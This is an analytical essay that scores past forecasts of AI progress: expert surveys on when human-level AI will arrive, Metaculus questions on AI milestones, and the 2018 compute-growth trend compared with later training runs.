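| Grace and colleagues, tasks | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, jobs | 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2138 |
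| Walsh, AI experts | 2017 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| GovAI, US public | 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median person | 2026 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, at or above the level of a typical person | 2043 |
| Ford | 2018 | "Human-level AI", with no further definition | 2099 (mean) |
| Zhang and colleagues, new sample | 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
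| Zhang and colleagues, same people as 2016 | 2019 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2076 |

The table hardly shows earlier dates for easier definitions of human-level AI, though an easier goal should be reached sooner. Walsh's experts were forecasting when machines would match a typical person in most professions, and they gave the same year as researchers forecasting when machines would beat everyone at everything. The new sample in 2019 also had an easier definition than the 2016 respondents and gave a slightly later date. Differences in wording push the 2019 date later, because that question asked when HLMI would "exist", while the 2016 respondents were told to think about feasibility and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Even so, the simplest reading is that many respondents had a general sense of how far away human-level AI was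 and paid little attention to the definition.

GovAI did not think that different definitions could explain why the public expected HLMI so much earlier than researchers did. One reason it gave was that a 2017 pilot poll, which it says used the researchers' own definition, produced similar results. But the pilot wording that GovAI reproduces refers to "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much lower bar than the researchers' definition. GovAI's other reason, that the gap is too large for definitions to explain, is more convincing.

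The gap between 2043 and 2060 for doing about 90% of paid tasks is also too large for differing definitions to explain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only for years at fixed probabilities, which produces earlier dates. More than a quarter of their complete answers came from a conference on human-level AI. Their regression results, converted into years, imply that attendees expected the 90% and 99% scenarios to take about half as long as other respondents did.

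### How the wording moved the answers

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked a smaller group the same about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations cannot be later than the date for tasks. But the forecast for occupations was 2138, 77 years later than the 2061 forecast for tasks.

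The medians before any curve-fitting show the same thing. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports that people asked about tasks gave a median 10% chance within 20 years, while those asked about occupations gave 0.01%.

Nobody knows why respondents gave such late dates for automating all occupations. They had first forecast dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. In 2016 they thought truck driving would take 10 to 13 years to automate and their own profession 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. Thinking about a hard case may have made automating every occupation seem harder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests other explanations. People may think of jobs as involving more physical work, or may have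 answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities matters too. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2019 people who named years for fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities for fixed years. The 57% appears to be a slip. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of the waiting time, in which naming years changes the result by −0.57. Converting that back into years gives

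e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57

so the waits were 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. That is still a large effect for a change that is logically irrelevant. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the effect was larger: the people who named years put HLMI 17 years away, and the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

This makes it hard to say which answer was the survey's forecast. The headline year of 2061 averages differing answers to two forms of the question and leaves out the answers about occupations. If HLMI arrived in 2050, the survey's forecast would be 11 or 88 years too late, depending on which answer is scored.

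The forecasts depended as much on who answered as on how the question was worded. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. Few of them seem to have realized how much they disagreed, since more than half guessed that their views differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

### The parts that have come due

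A forecast that spreads its probability over many years can already be scored on the early ones. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025. It did not happen, so their squared error is 0.01. The curve from the 2019 survey gave HLMI a 1.2% chance by 2025, for a squared error of about 0.0001. These scores are excellent, but they are almost no evidence of forecasting skill, because someone who thought HLMI was a thousand years away would have scored slightly better.

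The American public gave even odds of HLMI arriving by 2026, and by the author's own grading it had not arrived by early December. The definition behind that forecast covers almost all paid work, including physical work. Even Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still expected AGI to be a few years away in 2026. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better) whether or not the event happens, so the miss is weak evidence that the public's forecast was too early. The public also gave a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028, which will score 0.29 if HLMI has not arrived by then and 0.21 if it has.

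The date of one forecast has passed, but the forecast cannot be scored because the survey did not list which tasks to count. The median respondent to Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that AI could already do 21.5% of paid human tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 40% in 2023. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by tying their definition to O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up current occupations, so in principle someone could check each task.

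### What later revisions can show

Because there is so little to score, the best remaining evidence is what forecasters said later. In the fall of 2023, Grace and colleagues put the 2016 questions to 2,778 researchers, using the same definition of HLMI. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. A repeat of the survey in 2022 had put that date at 2060, so it moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The 50% date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

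The change in opinion between the surveys was real. The wording stayed the same, so framing effects should largely cancel out when the surveys are compared. Even the half of the 2023 sample that gave the later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for all 2022 respondents. The extra conferences in the 2023 sample did not noticeably affect the result.

To see what it implies, consider a group that gives HLMI a 30% chance by some fixed year and expects to say 40% next year. It already has its reasons for saying 40%, so it should say so now. In general,

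p(now) = E[p(later)]

where p is the probability that the group gives to a fixed event and E is the average over everything it might come to believe, weighted by how likely it thinks each possibility is. A well-calibrated group can revise its forecast a lot, since news is by nature unexpected. But nobody should be able to tell in advance which way the revision will go.

This rule applies to probabilities. The even-odds date should move slightly later with each year that passes without HLMI, because some early possibilities have been ruled out. On the 2019 curve, the absence of HLMI by 2025 pushes the date back by about six months. A group whose date slips by a full year every year is breaking the rule. Alexander calls this pattern Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who noticed that transformative AI always seemed to be about 30 years away. Among the 49 people who answered in both 2016 and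 2019, the date slipped by more than a year per year, although perhaps by chance.

A large revision does not by itself show that the earlier forecast was badly made. The 2016 answers, as Zhang and colleagues recombined them, gave HLMI about a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2047, and the 2023 answers gave it one in two. If the researchers were perfectly calibrated, HLMI would arrive by 2047 in about a third of all cases, and in at least half of the cases where their probability rose to one half. Their probability could therefore rise that far in up to about two-thirds of cases, so a rise of this size is compatible with good calibration. But if the 2023 date is nearer the truth, the dates from 2016 and 2019 were too late by a decade or more.

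The timing of the researchers' shift looks worse for them than its size. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and in April 2022 Google published results for a model called PaLM that seemed to confirm that larger models would keep improving. Alexander traces a sharp move toward earlier dates on the forecasting site Metaculus to that spring. The researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 had seen the same papers but gave almost the same date as in 2016. Researchers gave earlier dates in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. If the important evidence was already public in 2022, an outsider could have predicted which way the researchers' forecasts would move, which should not be possible if those forecasts were calibrated. But the 2022 researchers may have been right not to change their forecasts, and the 2023 ones may have been carried away by a popular product. The surveys don't show which explanation is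 correct.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, used trends in computing power to estimate an even chance of transformative AI by 2052, and in 2022 she changed the date to 2040. These revisions don't independently confirm one another, because everyone was reacting to the same few models and many of the forecasters read each other's work.

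Expert forecasts have not always moved earlier. Dates for human-level AI were later in the 2016 survey by Grace's team than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which surprised Grace given the progress in between. She thought her team's deliberately stricter definition might be part of the reason.

### What experts and laboratory leaders said in 2026

The 2023 survey was still the latest large survey of researchers in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a smaller panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, surveyed more recently, in April and May. The median expert put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with an exceptional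 record of forecasting other questions, was 2047.

Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panelist in each group gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts reach a 50% chance in about 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is close to researchers' forecasts in 2019, but the conditional date of 2050 is the fairer comparison because the curves in the researcher surveys are also conditional on HLMI coming eventually.

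The panel uses yet another definition. AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. Leaving out physical work should make the forecast date earlier, but the high standard should make it later. In 2026 the panel forecast a date for AGI for the first time, so there is no earlier date to compare. The experts slightly raised their estimate of how much AI would matter by 2040, a question the same people had answered nine months before.

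Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. Hassabis told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) in May that he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and that 2029 was possible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", as Gizmodo reported in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Elon Musk predicted that AGI would arrive in 2026, according to Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*, and less than four weeks of the year remain.

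These people see systems before the public does, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they also raise money based on what those systems may become. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, objects that many such predictions "have come and gone".

### Could the newer dates be wrong too?

A revised forecast shows that opinion has changed, but it doesn't make the forecasters any easier to score. The 2023 respondents still put the automation of all tasks and the automation of all occupations 69 years apart. Forecasters can also overreact. Alexander describes how Metaculus users moved the date for one general-AI question about 20 years earlier after GPT-3, added 15 years back for no obvious reason, and then moved it earlier again.

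One way to choose between the dates is to compare forecasters' records on questions that have already been resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group whose median date for HLMI was 2030 had been about right on benchmarks for 2025. This weakly favours the earlier dates, but predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is very different from predicting the automation of all work. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a person's dates for milestones and their date for HLMI, so accuracy on milestones may be a poor guide to accuracy on HLMI.

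The 2019 forecast is also wide enough that most competing forecasts could come true without counting heavily against it. It gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2107. It gives a 30% chance by 2047, the date from the 2023 survey, so arrival then would not be a serious miss. It gives only a 5% chance by 2030, so arrival by then would earn the researchers a Brier score of 0.90 for that year, close to the worst possible score of 1. Hassabis might turn out to be right about AGI in 2030 without HLMI arriving by then, since he talks about cognitive tasks and the 2019 definition also includes physical ones.

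## How did questions on forecasting sites turn out?

Most questions on forecasting sites run for months or a few years, so many that were open in 2018 and 2019 already have answers, unlike the forecasts of human-level AI. Metaculus forecasters did better on AI questions than they would have by always saying 50%, but worse than they did on the site's questions in general. Whether they expected progress too early or too late is less clear, because the answer depends on which questions one includes and when one takes the forecast.

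### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus users answer a yes-or-no question by entering a probability. For a question about a date or quantity, they shape a curve that spreads 100% probability over the possible answers.

The site combines these forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives extra weight to people with good records and then pushes the result toward 0% or 100%, to offset biases forecasters tend to share.

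When Metaculus scored its AI questions in 2023, the Metaculus Prediction did better than the Community Prediction, a plain median of users' forecasts, on 64 yes-or-no questions (a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207). The median did slightly better on 88 questions about dates and quantities (0.096 against 0.103 on the continuous version of the score). One of the analysts pointed out that the crowd was already overconfident on the worst-scoring of these questions, and the Metaculus Prediction's more elaborate method made this worse by making the forecasts more extreme.

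### Questions open in 2018 and 2019

The clearest miss was on the strategy game StarCraft II. On the Metaculus question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, the median forecast from 258 forecasters was 8 August 2019. The combined forecast gave a 50% probability to dates between 29 January 2019 and 29 July 2020. DeepMind announced on 24 January 2019 that AlphaStar had beaten a professional, so the median was six and a half months too late. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay on the site, says that before the contest began the community had expected the event to be 18 months away.

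DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 on 19 December 2018. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, it had won five straight matches against another professional, TLO, a week earlier, and DeepMind kept those matches secret. Using the match dates instead of the date the public learned of the wins makes only a few weeks' difference to the Metaculus forecast, but it decides the outcome of Brundage's. Early in 2017 he had given a 50% chance that AI would beat a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018. By the match dates it did, although the public did not know that when the deadline passed. Because he gave 50%, his Brier score is 0.25 either way.

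We can learn little from the direction of the community's error. A question about a date stays open until the event happens, and forecasters put their probability on future dates. The last median before a surprise announcement is therefore bound to be too late, however good the forecasters are. The 18-month forecast has the same problem, since the essay uses a forecast chosen from shortly before the event. A fairer test would use the forecast at a time fixed in advance, such as the end of a question's first year.

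In November 2019 a user posted a harder question, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, and no AI had done so when the question closed four years later. According to the essay on milestones, AI dominance of the game always seemed to be about seven months away. Scientific American reported that DeepMind considered its challenge complete, although AlphaStar still could not beat the world's best player. After that, the answer probably depended on whether anyone else would fund further work.

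In June 2018 Anthony (2018), a Metaculus user, asked in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* how well the best program would do at an upcoming contest. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "the vase would not fit in the box because it was too big", "it" means the vase, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the box. GPT-2's 70.7% on common-sense reasoning came from a test of this kind. The forecast from 77 people was 88.7%, but the organizers cancelled the contest, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous at the end of 2020, so the forecast can't be counted as right or wrong. The forecasters may well have been right to expect a lot of progress, because later language models improved greatly on a similar test in a standard set of language benchmarks.

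In August 2019, the user Tamay (2019) asked what share of that year's AI preprints, papers that authors post online before review, would be about language. The community forecast, from 33 people, was 16%, close to the actual share of 15.2%. The question was easy, though, because more than seven months of the year's papers were already online when it opened, and nearly all of them were by the time it closed.

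Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had long tried to predict the shape from the chain. Metaculus asked whether there would be a breakthrough in this before 2031, and set the threshold at 90 on a standard 100-point measure of accuracy. In November 2020 DeepMind (2020) reported that its program AlphaFold had reached a median of 87.0 on the hardest targets in CASP, the field's biennial contest. An essay on Metaculus noted that some people now considered the problem solved, and that in many cases the experiments used to check the predictions were no longer more reliable than the predictions.

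But 87 fell short of the 90 the question required. *metaculus questions*, a list of open questions from about 2021, shows the community giving a 99% chance of a breakthrough before 2031. In 2025 the forecast was still 99% and the question was still open, so one of the biggest scientific advances of the period has not yet counted in the site's scores.

Forecasters also gave a 90% chance that Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, would win the general category at the next CASP. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) resolved as no, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. The essay's author had given it a 40% chance, mainly because Alphabet might not compete.

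Metaculus has been slow to settle other questions. A group of 394 forecasters gave AI a 70% chance of doing credibly well by 2025 on the full mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test (*Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*). The question had closed by the end of 2024, but Metaculus had not yet ruled on it. The 70% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no.

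### What the analyses of many questions found

Charles Dillon, a forecaster, published an analysis of Metaculus's AI questions in July 2021, and Metaculus scored them itself in 2023. Later that year, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covered a set of questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned and a smaller, earlier set. The results are not directly comparable because the analyses used forecasts from different points in a question's life. A forecast at closing time should score better than an early one, because people know more by then.

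| Analysis | Resolved questions | Forecast used | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon | 41 yes-or-no, 16 quantities, 7 dates | A quarter of the way through each question's life | 11 yes-or-no events happened, against 17.5 expected |
| Metaculus | 64 yes-or-no, 88 dates and quantities | Average over the time each question was open | Community Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions |
| Prieto, commissioned questions | 69 quantities, out of 111 questions | At closing | No bias overall, but errors in opposite directions by subject |
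| Prieto, late 2019 and early 2020 | 23 yes-or-no, 11 quantities | At closing | No bias |

Dillon's yes-or-no questions asked whether AI would do a particular thing by a given date. If the questions were independent and the crowd perfectly calibrated, 11 or fewer would come true only about 2.5% of the time. The questions are not independent, so the real chance is higher, and Dillon found only weak evidence that the community expected progress too early. Half of the questions ran for 77 days or less, which makes them a poor guide to forecasts several years ahead.

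The Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what a calibrated crowd would expect from those probabilities, so it did not reveal the shortfall. The score depends on the size of each error, regardless of direction, so a crowd whose errors mostly go the same way can still score well.

Eight of Dillon's 16 quantities changed faster than forecast and eight changed more slowly, which suggests no bias in either direction. But the forecasters were much too confident. Only two quantities fell inside the range that they had given a 50% chance of containing the answer, when about eight should have.

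Metaculus published its own analysis partly in response to a critic who had calculated a Brier score of 0.237, close to the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would give. The critic's figure covered only a subset of the questions, and the score on the full set was 0.207. The 64 questions drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, but 64 questions is a small sample no matter how many people forecast on them.

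Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions in Prieto's main set in 2019, but some opened only in 2021, and most of the forecasts he scored date from late 2020 and early 2021, after GPT-3 came out. The set is therefore weaker evidence of expectations at the time of GPT-2 than its commissioning date suggests.

Prieto found no bias across all 69 questions, but the errors are clear when the questions are split by subject. Results were higher than the median forecast on 20 of 32 questions about benchmark scores, but on only 2 of 17 about numbers of papers, 2 of 10 about computing and 3 of 10 about economic indicators. The economic errors were small enough to be due to chance.

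Forecasters seem to have underestimated benchmark results because they stuck too closely to the current record. As months passed without a new result, they lowered their forecasts toward the record, and then somebody published a better result. The underestimates were consistent but small. On 15 of the 32 benchmark questions, the result fell in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, compared with an expected eight, but the median forecast on those 15 was never off by more than about 8%. The 32 questions covered only 13 benchmarks, most of them two or three times with different dates, so they provide much less evidence than 32 independent questions would.

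Some of the overestimates were far larger. The best graphics chips in January 2022 offered about a third of the performance per dollar that forecasters had expected, because prices soared after the pandemic. Forecasters also assumed that the rapid growth in papers on language processing would continue, and expected about 9,600 in the year to January 2022. There were about 8,100.

Prieto suggests that AI does better than expected on tests and worse than expected in the world, but doubts this reading. Many of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, so they had little to do with AI. Paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT, which changed how much attention AI received.

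Despite the prize money, forecasters did worse in this tournament than Metaculus users usually do. Prieto used a version of the log score in which higher is better and a flat forecast over the whole range gets 0. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about dates and quantities, and about 30% of the tournament forecasts did worse than a flat one. The questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less effort into them.

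Experienced Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered the earlier set of questions in late 2019 and early 2020, closer to the period of GPT-2. They did much better, with an average of 1.77 on the 11 quantities. Prieto found no bias in either direction, and very weak evidence that the forecasters were too cautious on the 23 yes-or-no questions and would have scored better with probabilities nearer 0% or 100%. With only 34 questions, neither finding rules out a moderate bias.

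### How the choice of questions creates a bias

Brundage noticed that every error in his 2017 forecasts came from expecting too much of AI in the short term. He had expected programs to do well at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, to recognize speech better than people, and to make an impressive advance in carrying skills from one task to another. None of these happened in 2017.

He also saw why the pattern might be misleading. Most of his forecasts set a minimum for what AI would do, and he gave each of them more than a 50% chance. Such a forecast can look wrong only if AI does less than expected. If someone lists the advances they think likely, their errors will be overestimates, even if their probabilities are perfect.

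Adding up the probabilities avoids the problem. Nine of his resolved forecasts were about AI making some advance in 2017. Their probabilities sum to 5.9, and five came true, so he expected slightly too much, but a difference of less than one event is no evidence of bias. He reported a Brier score of 0.22 instead of the recalculated 0.21 because he included a forecast he had said he would leave out, on how the advance in carrying over skills would happen.

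He did best where he extended a trend in published scores, as he had for Atari, and worst where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on how fashionable a research area was. The preprint forecasts fit this pattern only partly, because the Metaculus crowd also extended a trend and the growth in preprints slowed.

Early results on date questions are misleading in the opposite direction. Only 7 of the 41 date questions that Dillon examined had resolved by 2021, and six of those events came sooner than the community had forecast. This is not strong evidence that the forecasts were too late, because Dillon could score only the events that had already happened.

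Suppose that forecasters give each of 100 events a 10% chance of happening within two years and a 50% chance within ten, and that these probabilities are exactly right. After two years, about ten events will have happened, all well before their median dates. An analyst who scores only those ten will conclude that the forecasts were much too late.

Dillon therefore looked at the unresolved questions as well. The community had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of having happened by then. Using the lowest probability in each of Dillon's bands, the expected number was at least 5.75, and four happened. This is weak evidence in the other direction, that the forecasts were too early, and resolving one disputed question differently would remove most of the difference.

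Scores also depend on which questions have been settled. Dillon heard in 2021 that up to 40 overdue AI questions would soon be settled, but 18 months later they had not been. Prieto's sample included the 69 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023 and left out 42 others, many of which were not yet due. If clear successes are easier to settle than ambiguous near misses, the sample over-represents events that happened.

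Other questions depend on whether anyone attempts the task. The record for Montezuma's Revenge was 43,791 points in both January 2022 and February 2023, while the median forecast for the later date was about 1.5 million. Researchers had probably lost interest in the game. Some people who wrote AI questions for Metaculus anticipated this problem and recruited a panel of AI researchers to judge whether something would have been possible, even if nobody had done it.

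A bigger gap is the subjects the questions didn't cover. About 20 of the questions in the *metaculus questions* list that were already running by the end of 2019 concern AI. Five ask about an AI catastrophe, such as when one would happen or how many people it would kill. Others ask about Lego, robot football, live poker, the mathematics SAT, laws on AI, realistic two-minute videos and whether AI would make people laugh. The site also had a question about when a training run would use Avogadro's number of operations. None of the 20 asks how many people would talk to a chatbot, whether students would hand in essays written by one, or what companies would earn from selling chatbots. The list leaves out questions that closed before 2021, so somebody may have asked about these. But the site's users could score well on the questions they had and still have overlooked what AI would mostly be used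 for.

Some questions expired before the events they asked about happened. In 2016 Metaculus asked whether AI would beat several professional poker players at once, and forecasters were close to undecided. The deadline passed without a win, and the site did not ask again. Pluribus won two years later, when there was no open forecast to score.

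## Did computing power grow as expected, and did deep learning reach its expected limits?

Computing power is easier to measure than most things about AI, so some of the most exact forecasts of 2018 and 2019 were about it. They predicted growth sooner than it happened. Several well-known sceptics at the time expected deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, to reach its limits. But GPT-2 came from deep learning, and so have most of the advances since.

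### The trend OpenAI reported

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000 times. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, gives a doubling every two years, which would have meant a sevenfold increase. (The post first gave 3.5 months, the figure that AI Impacts quoted.)

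The chart behind the claim, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image-recognition program to the DeepMind program that taught itself Go in 2017. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and running time, and then by a guess at the share of that speed the chips achieved, usually a third. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Its estimate for AlphaGo Zero was 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

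OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Such a trend can stop when budgets stop growing. OpenAI gave no date or probability for the trend's future in its post. It wrote only that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term, a claim that no outcome could prove wrong. An addendum in November 2019 was just as hedged.

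Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was much firmer when he told a US House committee in 2018, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years".

### How long could it last?

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, quoted Brockman and called the prediction bold. Computing per run was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of an operation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. From these rates, he calculated that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, almost as fast as its size.

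He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and the US government $200 billion, about 1% of national income. Companies could then keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for five or six. Specialized chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so the trend could last ten years at most.

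Carey's calculation contains a small error. He worked out that a tenfold increase takes 0.97 years, then used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, which should be 1.03. With the error corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and the limits come a few months sooner. The error hardly affects the conclusion, because the trend broke long before it reached any of the limits. Carey had said that his figures were upper bounds and that the trend might stop earlier.

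Carey also calculated when the trend would pass the computing needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. Using the median estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁸ operations a second, that is about 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend held, a training run would reach that level within 3.5 years, by early 2022. The largest known run, according to the research group Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Training runs therefore reached roughly that level about three and a half years later than the trend implied. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of more than 10¹¹, so choosing a different one could have given almost any date. Carey also cautioned that matching the brain's computing would produce a comparable mind only with an equally efficient learning algorithm.

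### What the trend implied for the end of 2019

From AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 to the end of 2019 is 26 months. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that gives

26 / 3.4 ≈ 7.6 doublings, and 2^7.6 ≈ 200

so the largest run should have been about 200 times the size of AlphaGo Zero, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of training runs, lists DeepMind's AlphaStar as the largest by that date, at 1.1 × 10²³. That is smaller than AlphaGo Zero by OpenAI's count, and almost 300 times short of the trend.

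| Model | Published | Operations (Epoch AI) | OpenAI's trend, continued from AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁹ |
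| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The last column is the author's own calculation. On Epoch AI's figures, Gemini 1.0 Ultra reached the level expected by the end of 2019 in December 2023, four years late. Brockman's five years of growth would have meant roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power by mid-2023. GPT-4, the largest training run by then, used about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

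These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a 90% range of a factor of three either way for its most confident entries and a factor of 31 for its most speculative. The speculative entries include GPT-4, whose figure Epoch AI estimated from secondhand reports. Even an error of a factor of 31 would not close the gap in the last rows of the table.

The AlphaGo Zero estimate is a bigger problem, because Epoch AI's database now lists the program at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 250 times below OpenAI's figure. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), also from Epoch AI, still placed it above 10²³. The estimates may differ in how they count the games the program played against itself, which used far more computing than the learning steps. On the newer figures, a Google translation system held the record in October 2017 at 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, and the record grew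 about 17-fold by the end of 2019. On OpenAI's count, the record did not grow at all. The forecast of 200-fold growth was far too early on either count.

### The Avogadro question

Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) asked whether a training run would reach about 6 × 10²³ operations before the end of that year. The question was open from 17 January to 15 March. The 68 forecasters gave it a 70% chance, but it resolved as no, for a Brier score of 0.49.

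Avogadro's number is less than four times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, so a doubling every 3.4 months would have reached it by May 2018, the month OpenAI's post came out. On that trend, the event was already overdue by January 2019, so the forecasters' 30% chance that it would still not have happened by December shows they had some doubt about the trend.

But extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero probably gives too high an estimate, because it was a record, and records tend to lie above a fitted line. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that a run in April 2021 would have needed about 100 times the computing of GPT-3 to stay on the fitted line. Working back from that figure, the line crossed Avogadro's number around September 2019 and reached about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the end of the year. Someone who partly believed in the trend could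 reasonably have said 70%.

They may also have had a wrong figure for AlphaStar, which DeepMind announced a week after the question opened. A commenter on Lyzhov's post recalled an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times Avogadro's number and enough to resolve the question as yes. It assumed that 600 versions of the program had each trained for 14 days on 16 of Google's AI chips. Lyzhov thought that the 14 days covered the whole league of versions, which DeepMind had added one after another. Using the details DeepMind published that October, he got 2 × 10²³. Another commenter corrected this to 6 × 10²² because Lyzhov had confused chips with boards that hold several chips. In Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass Avogadro's number was Google's FLAN in September 2021, about 20 months after the deadline.

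### Why the trend looked so steep

Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. He counted less than one doubling in the three years after 2018, compared with about ten in the three years before. He thought GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, which is close to Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. These figures suggest that the largest budgets had barely changed in two and a half years.

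*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) offered a better explanation than a sudden stop. It covered 123 systems, while OpenAI had fitted its line to 15. The training compute of most models had doubled about every six months since 2010, with no break. In late 2015, a few rich companies started building models 100 to 1,000 times larger than the rest, beginning with AlphaGo, and the compute used for these then doubled about every ten months. OpenAI had drawn a single line from the ordinary models of 2012 to the much larger ones of 2017, so it counted a one-off jump in spending as part of the yearly growth rate.

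Sevilla and colleagues' account fits the growth in computing power from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which came 61 months later. Doubling every six months for that long gives a factor of about 1,150. The total increase was 300,000-fold, which leaves a jump of about 260, well within their range. But they had only 16 very large models to work with, chose them partly by eye and said that they were not confident in the distinction between these models and the rest.

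Growth has been quite steady since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that computing power for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range: four to six times), which means doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for the most compute-intensive models. Doubling every 3.4 months would mean growing more than elevenfold a year, and after six years the total would be more than 100 times higher than at the fivefold rate. Metaculus users also overestimated how much computing power a dollar would buy by 2022.

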